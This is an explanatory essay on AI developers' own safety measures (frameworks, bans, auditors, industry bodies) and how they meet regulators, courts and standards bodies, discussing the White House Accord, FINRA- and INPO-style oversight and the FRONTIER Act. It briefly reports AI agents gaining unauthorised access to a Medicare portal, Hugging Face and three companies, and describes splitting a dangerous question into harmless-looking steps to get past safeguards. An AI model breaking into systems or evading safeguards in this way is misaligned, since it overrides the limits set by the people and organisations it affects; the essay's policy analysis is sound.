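# AI developers' own safety measures and the regulators, standards bodies and civil institutions they meet

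## What developers' safety channels are and which institutions they meet

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For safety, they test models before release, block some requests, close accounts, and publish policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Much of this resembles work that public and civil institutions already do or claim as their own. Regulators license risky products, police investigate suspected crimes, courts hear complaints, and standards bodies write technical rules. A parallel channel is a route that a developer sets up and controls for safety work that an existing institution also does or claims.

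A channel counts as a developer's safety channel if the developer controls it. A developer that hands over records under a court order is using the court's channel, but one that decides under its own policy whether to tell the police about a user is running its own parallel channel, even if the same detective reads the message in both cases.

### Six kinds of channel

| Channel | What the developer does | Whose work it touches |
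|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publishes a policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them | Legislatures and regulators that set safety duties |
| Usage rules and account bans | Writes terms of use, monitors accounts and closes those that break the terms | Police, courts and consumer regulators |
| Restricted release | Gives its strongest models, or some of their abilities, only to customers it approves | Licensing and export-control authorities, and regulators of single sectors such as finance |
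| Selected external evaluators | Picks outside organisations to test its models or check its safety claims | Government testing institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Incident disclosure | Decides when to report a failure, to whom and in what detail | Cyber-security agencies, regulators and the governments or firms that the failure harmed |
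| Industry bodies | Agrees common standards with its competitors | Standards bodies and competition authorities |

Developers still do most of the testing under their safety frameworks in-house. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews under its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adds red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards with role play, misleading instructions or repeated questions. In-house testing lets staff find a weakness during training and repair it before release, but the methods are still unsettled. According to Kumari, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves once a conversation develops. Any weaknesses in a developer's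 tests also affect regulators that rely on the results.

Older institutions have also begun to act on the same models. The law firm TLT (2026) describes a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of how financial firms are preparing for frontier models with cyber capabilities. It also describes a child safety lawsuit in which Florida wants restrictions on OpenAI's future model development. A state court could therefore also consider a decision that OpenAI makes about its next model under its own framework.

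The newest channel is an industry body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members, who are US brokers. It works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the three AI companies intend to start their body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

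According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, the body would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself. CAISI already does some of that testing, but some members of the working group thought its resources were too small. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. Agreements on standards between rivals also raise questions of competition law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

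### Legitimacy, accountability and trust

Arguments about these channels turn on three terms that are easy to run together.

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines legitimacy as a general perception that what an organisation does is desirable or proper within some social system of norms. People may accept a developer's rule on account bans because it serves them (pragmatic legitimacy), because they think it is right (moral legitimacy), or because every online service closes accounts and they take the practice for granted (cognitive legitimacy). Cognitive legitimacy does little to settle who ought to decide, since people can get used to almost any arrangement. In a dispute over authority, a body has legitimacy when people accept, for reasons they can examine, that it has the right to make a decision.

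Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, divided those reasons into two sorts. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the governed, directly or through people they elect, and output legitimacy comes from policies that solve common problems. Scharpf held that strength in one cannot fully make up for a deficit in the other, and that the need for legitimacy grows with the interests at stake. A spam filter needs less of it than a rule on who may do research on viruses. He also explained that independent central banks and regulators, though unelected, fit into a democracy because a legislature sets their purposes and means, and ordinary legislation can reverse their choices or end their independence. A developer's claim to decide rests mostly on output legitimacy. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*,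 added a third source, "throughput", which is the quality of the process between input and output, including its openness to consultation.

Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about the European Union, and a company refusing a customer differs from a government commanding a citizen. The comparison is weak where the customer can go elsewhere and stronger where only a few firms offer anything similar. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes the comparison directly, arguing that companies that set the guardrails for models used worldwide in effect hold public authority without the usual public authorisation. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's content decisions. Such a panel can make the way Meta moderates speech more acceptable, but it does not justify Meta having that power.

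Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability more strictly than everyday use does, and breaks it into parts that an observer can look for separately. An actor, such as a developer, is obliged to tell a forum what it did, and to explain and justify it. The forum is a specific person or body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, that can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as bad publicity. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they may come from somewhere other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can prompt a parliament to act.

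By this test, a published safety framework is transparency, which Bovens treats only as a precondition of accountability because no particular forum has to examine what the actor publishes. Asking the public to comment on a draft policy is participation, because it comes before the decision and accountability comes after it. Voluntary audits are harder to classify. Bovens gives them as an example of an obligation that an actor can impose on itself, but he also says that the actor must not be free to give any account it pleases. A developer that can dismiss its auditor or keep the report private still has much of that freedom.

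US regulation of medical devices that contain AI has all the parts of an accountability system, and Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates it "strong" on accountability. Reviews before marketing, public decision summaries and a database of adverse events provide information. Advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the Food and Drug Administration can issue a recall or withdraw its authorisation. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and describes developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design among them, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

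*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. The paper distinguishes trust from cooperation. An employee can cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, a hospital may keep using a model from a company it distrusts because it has no other supplier, so sales figures are poor evidence of trust.

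*Trust or Check?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of repeated dealings between users and the creators of AI systems, measures trust by how rarely users check. It finds that when checking is easier, creators have a reason to behave well and users can better match their trust to what creators do. It also finds it essential that users never trust completely. More trust in a developer is therefore a gain only if the developer has earned it, which somebody has to keep checking.

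### Four relations, and one case

A parallel channel can act where no institution does, give an institution evidence, replace the institution, or conflict with it. In a hypothetical case, the same channel could do each of these in turn with hardly any change.

A biologist at a small company asks a model how to alter a virus so that it spreads more easily between mammals. The developer's filter blocks the request under a rule written by the developer's staff, and the developer closes her account the next day.

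If the biologist's country has no law on such requests and no agency that looks at them, the developer has stopped something that nobody else would have stopped. But nobody outside the company hears of it, and her appeal goes through a web form to the same company. In Bovens's terms, the biologist is the actor and the developer is the forum, since it can question her, judge her and cut her off. Unless she sues over her contract, the developer answers to no one for how it uses these powers.

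If the developer sends the blocked request and the account details to a public agency with legal powers over dangerous pathogens, the channel feeds evidence to that agency. The company's rule still closed the account, but officials acting under a statute decide whether anything more happens to the biologist, and she can challenge their decision in court. The weakness is that the agency sees only the requests that the filter caught and the developer chose to pass on, and it cannot work out from those alone how many the filter missed.

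Replacement is hard to notice because it looks the same to the biologist as the gap. Suppose the agency used to review such experiments, and the government dismisses the reviewers, saying that developers' filters now catch the dangerous ones. The biologist would see the same block and the same web form. But company staff would now make a decision that officials used to make under a law that voters' representatives could amend. The officials gave reasons, and she had a right to appeal. The filter may even work better than the reviewers did, which would improve output, but the public would have less input.

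The channel conflicts with the agency if the agency has already licensed her experiment, say for work on a vaccine. The developer has then refused her on the basis of a few lines of text, even though officials have examined and approved her laboratory. The agency cannot order the company to reopen her account unless a law gives it power over the developer, and private companies may ordinarily turn customers away. Police who are watching a suspect may instead want the account to stay open, because closing it warns the suspect.

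The same filter can have several of these relationships with institutions at once. If a developer sells in a hundred countries and applies one rule in all of them, that rule will fill a gap in some countries and contradict a licence in others.

### July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
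- November 2023: The British government launches what is now the UK AI Security Institute.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose models.
- September 2025: California enacts a law on the safety frameworks of frontier developers.
- June 2026: An OpenAI agent gains unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer; the prime minister makes this public on 23 September, as Fladgate records.
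- Mid-September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on the industry to slow down and to give outside evaluators permanent access.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms the plan for an industry standards body.
- Late September 2026: OpenAI cancels the release of its latest model over safety concerns.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.
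- 10 November 2026: Australia announces that it will legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and propose a regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI ask for tighter rules and point to their own voluntary pauses, as Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports.
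- 3 December 2026: US officials meet the Accord's signatories, who agree to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Developers disagree about how they should be governed. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five of them. Anthropic wants a new agency that can block a release, and Microsoft proposed a licensing regulator in 2023. OpenAI wants to build up CAISI but does not address whether it should be able to halt a model. Google prefers an industry-funded body, supervised by government, to which developers would certify their own models. Meta rejects review before release and instead offers the government partly trained models and technical staff.

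People in this debate disagree about who should make the final decision when a developer and a public institution judge the same risk differently, and about whether good results could ever entitle a developer to make it. Few object to developers testing their own models or blocking dangerous requests.

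## The case for leaving safety to developers, with existing law behind them

One view is that developers should make the final decision on safety, and that courts, prosecutors and consumer regulators should deal with those who decide badly. Meta and the Trump administration come closest to this view. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, defends much of it but has also published some of the sharper criticism of it. All three would rely on law that already binds every company, such as liability for harm and the ban on deceiving customers, and see little need for officials to license models in advance.

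### Expertise and speed

A developer's staff have watched a model throughout its training and can run it without its safeguards. A legal commentary on Mondaq accepts that developers have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack. Trump made the same point to reporters on 29 September 2026: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

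A company may know about a danger and still not act on it. Duball also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In company emails that the newspaper saw, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. If the report is right, OpenAI's managers overrode staff who had the relevant expertise. Developers' expertise is a good reason for them to run the tests, but a weaker reason to give them the final decision on the results.

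The second argument is that models change faster than statutes. According to the Mondaq commentary, rules that prescribe every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and independent tests would remain useful longer. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

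Early rules could also lock in bad tests. Anthropic was still questioning the value of refusal rates in November 2026. If Congress had required a minimum refusal rate in 2024, developers might still be training their models to meet it.

These are good reasons to keep technical detail out of statutes, but they don't show that a scheme has to be voluntary. Congress could require controls and independent tests and let a regulator update the details, as the Mondaq commentary itself suggests.

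### Meta's position

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He argues that hoping for an absolute power, however enlightened, to look after people has not led to safe outcomes in the past. On this reasoning, a single gatekeeper for AI models would itself be a danger.

Zuckerberg's practical target was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers offer the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Zuckerberg thinks 30 days is a long time at the current pace of development. He wants developers to share checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training, so that officials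 can use and test them before training ends, as Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* explains. Pielemeier and colleagues note in their comparison of company positions his warning that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month".

Early access would give officials more time to prepare defences. But a checkpoint may lack abilities the model gains later in training, and this proposal would give officials no power to hold the model back if they found something alarming.

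Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta gives that power to its own board, which approves the safety criteria for releases and reviews whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg wrote that it was in nobody's interest, including his own, for one person to decide alone how superintelligence develops. In *Manifesto Destiny*, a Cato Institute analysis, Frazier (2026) welcomes much of Zuckerberg's essay but doubts that Meta will follow through. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies but later stopped, and Frazier thinks the Oversight Board has largely fallen short of expectations.

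Meta has since moved towards outside checks. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of external audits in its August position. On 15 September, Zuckerberg said that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that other labs "can just do this too", according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, which includes an external auditor. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, reports, citing one source, that he began thinking about what became the Accord at a state dinner the week before.

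### The administration's position

The Trump administration has mostly preferred making agreements with developers to imposing rules on them. Constantin (2026) writes in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that by early September 2026, every binding review of AI models proposed in Washington had become voluntary. Even the two designs then under consideration for a regulator would have put industry in charge.

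Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that officials met the large developers in August to settle how the voluntary reviews would work but kept the resulting framework private, and that smaller AI companies objected. The secrecy hurts the framework's legitimacy because outsiders can't read the rules or examine the reasons for them.

Trump said in mid-September that the country already had guardrails for AI and that China would benefit if people came to doubt the technology. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The same day, Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse models. Those agencies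 can pursue a criminal who uses a model, but they are less suited to judging whether a developer tested it carefully enough.

The administration has also acted without the developers' agreement when it saw a threat to national security. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. The same month, it pressed Meta, then the only major US developer without a review agreement, to submit its models for voluntary review. Meta said it hoped to sign soon. A developer may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that can cut off its foreign customers.

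### The White House Accord

The main product of this approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Co-founder Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Trump then posted the accord on his social network, Truth Social, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

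The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | What each company promised | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways | How strong a control must be to count as "robust" |
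| Internal checking team | To empower a team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work and that staff fix any problems | What the team may do if managers disagree with it |
| External auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Who qualifies as independent, how the auditor must test, and whether the public sees the results |
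| Board committee | To have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditors and make sure that the company fixes any problems | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. As the Mondaq commentary points out, it contains no penalties or audit standards, and it names no agency to supervise compliance and no auditors. The companies may choose and pay their own auditors. Each company gives its account to a committee of its own directors, which is the "forum" in Bovens's terms.

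The third layer is also narrow, because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what those controls are intended to do. A company with weak controls that work as designed could therefore get a good report.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They committed to the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them, and wrote that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start".

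On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The first deadlines came on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to CNA, each company is to hire an auditor and, by 31 December 2026, form its internal team and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

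These dates give outsiders something to check, which the original text did not. But the auditors are due a month before the standards for the controls they will assess, and those standards are internal.

### What existing law can add

The Cato Institute argues that the Accord has more force than its voluntary form suggests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promises an outside audit but does not get one could face a case without any new law. Cato also expects audits to help the courts, because after an accident a judge could use the records to tell a reckless developer from one that followed the best practice of the time. Because companies choose their own auditors, the government does not have to run a licensing system.

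Cato finds several gaps in the same scheme:

- A new developer that never signed the Accord has broken no promise, and smaller companies had no say in rules that may later apply to them.
- The Accord does not settle who decides whether controls are "robust", or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action.
- Sanctions could range from fines to a de facto market ban through export controls, and it is unclear whether officials would wait for a court case or settlement before imposing them.

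The Accord gives no agency a formal role, but Cato concludes that the executive has wide latitude to punish developers with little justification, and calls this "ripe for abuse".

The vagueness of "robust" weakens the FTC argument in particular. It would be easy to prove that a company hadn't hired an auditor, but the company could defend almost any control as robust. The quality of the controls matters more for safety than whether there is an auditor. Duball also notes that Trump left the FTC out of his list of agencies that would deal with misuse.

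Liability for harm does not depend on a promise. Zuckerberg said developers would face "significant" liability if their models caused harm, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share sale. The prospect of such claims gives a company a reason to be careful, though Anthropic also said it was unclear which laws would apply to harm from chatbots. The courts may settle some of this, for instance in a California class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

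Meta's own history shows that this kind of law can be strong but slow. Without admitting wrongdoing, the company agreed in 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The sum is large even for Meta, but by then children had been using the products for years. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, payment after the harm would be a poor substitute for preventing it.

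### Leaving when safety becomes expensive

The main objection to a voluntary scheme is that a company can leave it when it begins to cost money. Zuckerberg's answer is that unsafe models cost more. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, because customers will choose agents they can trust. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent to strengthen its security, without asking competitors to do the same. OpenAI's cancelled release in September also shows that a developer will sometimes give up revenue without a legal order. In both cases, though, the company's own managers had decided that the risk was too high, so neither case shows what a company would do if an auditor saw a danger that its managers did not.

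The FTC also has less power over a company that leaves the Accord openly. Secretly stopping audits while still advertising them is deceptive, but stopping them after announcing a withdrawal may not be. The company would still be liable for harm, and Cato suggests that courts might come to treat the Accord's practices as industry custom and judge even non-members by them. That would make leaving riskier, but judges would have to establish the standard case by case.

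Companies can also decline to make a promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other AI companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Canada and five other governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta, which both signed the Accord, had not joined, and neither had the US government.

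Companies would have less reason to leave the Accord if they faced a credible threat of legislation, and its sentence on codification can be read as such a threat. But Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI and Congress is at an impasse, so the threat is weak for now. If, as Zuckerberg warns, the United States could lose its lead by waiting a month, a company could also lose its lead over a rival that way, which would give it a strong reason to drop a promise to wait.

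## The case for industry oversight supervised by government

A developer loses less by delaying a release for a month if its rivals have to wait too. One group of proposals would therefore have private bodies check every frontier developer's models, under a public agency that licenses, supervises and can overrule those bodies. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* sets out the reasoning. A company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would have paid for its next model. A rule that binds every company could solve this problem, which no company can solve alone.

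Supporters expect the private body to have what government lacks, such as the money to match what developers pay engineers. The government agency adds legal force and is accountable, at least in principle, to elected politicians. Stockbroking and nuclear power in the United States already work roughly this way.

### FINRA and the brokers

With few exceptions, a US firm that trades securities for the public must join FINRA. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It licenses securities professionals, monitors the markets daily for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes.

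To make a new rule, FINRA files a draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which asks for public comment and then approves or rejects it. FINRA's staff inspect member firms and can bring a case before a FINRA panel, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat because membership is compulsory. An expelled broker loses most of its business, whereas a developer that leaves the White House Accord can go on selling its models.

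US courts have also limited how much of this power a private body may use alone. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the broker would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution requires this review. An industry body that could keep an AI model off the American market might well need the same kind of government review.

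Two layers of supervision can still miss a fraud. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA, and Madoff had once sat on the board of its predecessor. He ran his fraud through an advisory business that FINRA said it had no authority to inspect. The SEC had that authority and received repeated warnings, but it didn't uncover the fraud before he confessed in 2008.

### INPO and the nuclear operators

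In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down after a fairly minor cooling fault. Investigators blamed badly designed instruments and alarms and poor emergency training, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident. The failures at one plant had hurt every operator, and in December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at any plant could ruin the owners of all the others.

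INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other power companies, who watch the operators and compare their work with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and gives its report to the company without publishing it. The ratings also circulate among the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses the plant is putting at risk. Poor ratings can also raise a company's insurance premiums, since the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account.

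INPO cannot close a plant, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can, and the Commission keeps its own inspectors on site. At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other companies through INPO had much more effect once the Commission had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. In 1987 the Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the operating company's directors a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

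Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s, and no US commercial plant has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since. INPO's contribution is hard to determine because the Commission tightened its own rules in the same years, and every operator had joined INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. Both bodies also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid.

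Competition would make it harder for an AI version of INPO to get developers to share information about faults. American power companies in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so a company could tell the others about a fault without losing customers to them. Frontier developers sell to the same customers, and an accident at one might benefit another. The Live Science article, an opinion piece by a scholar of organisational disasters, also points out that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms. It concludes that private coordination works only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority.

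### Google's two proposals

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes an AI version of this arrangement, called a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would fund it, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it. Its board would include both independent directors and company representatives. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member.

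The FARO would begin by having each developer confirm, before releasing a materially new model, that it had followed its own safety framework. An outside auditor would check these confirmations once a year. Audits against common technical standards would come later, after the FARO had adopted some. This order makes sense while the tests are still unsettled, but in the early years a developer with a weak framework could pass just by following it.

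Google also wants three protections for the companies under audit. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to the findings before the report became final, and the final report would go to the FARO in confidence. Google wants these protections to keep trade secrets and sensitive security findings from being disclosed. However, an auditor might never see important evidence outside the predefined set, such as an email, and the public would not learn what the auditor found.

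In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA that would test the models themselves. Industry would provide most of its money, and its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs.

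Developers would at first submit their strongest models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would also write tests that developers had not seen, so they could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

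Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that the agency Anthropic wants could block releases from its first day. Hassabis would wait until the tests had been shown to work, but he did not say who would decide that. If the industry body decided, developers would have a say in when their own obligations began.

Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A few days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. By early December, the closest thing to such a body was the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning without government oversight.

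### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have private organisations compete to check AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license these independent verification organisations (IVOs). To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would assess a developer.

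The duty to hire an IVO would fall on developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The process would then run as follows:

1. The IVO gets access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to say how it will correct any problems, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough.
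4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend work on the model or its release. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

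The bill goes further than pre-release review, because IVOs would also assess models that developers use only internally. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, note that one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing. Anthropic found out only months later that its models had broken into three companies. The public learned of these failures because the developers chose to disclose them, and Freedman and Hadfield argue that nobody outside the companies was responsible for finding them. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill.

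Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who also supports the bill, likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom argues that competing IVOs would improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. But people hurt in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

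Two parts of the bill are weaker than they first appear. It would fine developers up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file the reports, but its list of violations does not include ignoring the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's rules might make some corrections compulsory. The bill also treats safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. To apply that test, a private firm might have to weigh new medicines against the chance of an epidemic. Congress would set the purpose, as Scharpf's account of independent agencies requires, but leave a political judgement to the IVO.

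Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The bill faces opposition over federal preemption because it would override state rules on the same subject, such as Illinois's audit law. Even if Congress passed it quickly, developers would have up to a year after the first IVO was ready to work before they had to hire one.

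### California's voluntary version

California has already enacted a scheme of this kind, although developers do not have to use it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors gain and lose IVO status. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

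A developer might still want an IVO's approval. If somebody sues it over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit under the state's criteria as relevant, though not conclusive, so approval could help a careful developer defend itself. But a developer that expects a bad report can avoid asking for one.

AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version also let the public report misconduct by auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

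| Design | Who licenses or supervises | Who pays | Who can face sanctions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | A federal department, still to be chosen | Mostly the industry | Member developers, though Google names no penalties | Proposal |
| Hassabis's standards body | The federal government, with no agency named | Mostly the industry | Eventually, developers whose models fail the tests, which they could not deploy in the US | Proposal |
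| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce licenses IVOs | The developer hires the IVO | Developers (fines and emergency orders) and IVOs (loss of licence) | House bill, in committee when last reported in September |
| SB 813 | California's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | The developer, if it chooses to hire an IVO | IVOs, which can lose their designation | Law from 1 January 2027, with criteria due a year later |
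| AB 1405 | California registers auditors | The state, at least in part, under the 2025 version | Auditors; the 2025 version let the public report misconduct | Signed in September 2026 |

Suppose that a week before release, outside testers find that a model will explain how to make a virus more contagious if the user splits the question into harmless-looking steps. The FARO's early audits would not necessarily include such a test, and the developer could release the model if its own framework allowed it. The body Hassabis proposes could keep the model off the American market once its tests were compulsory. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that judged the danger imminent would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the release. Under SB 813, the testers could tell the developer, but the law would not stop the developer from releasing the model.

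### Capture

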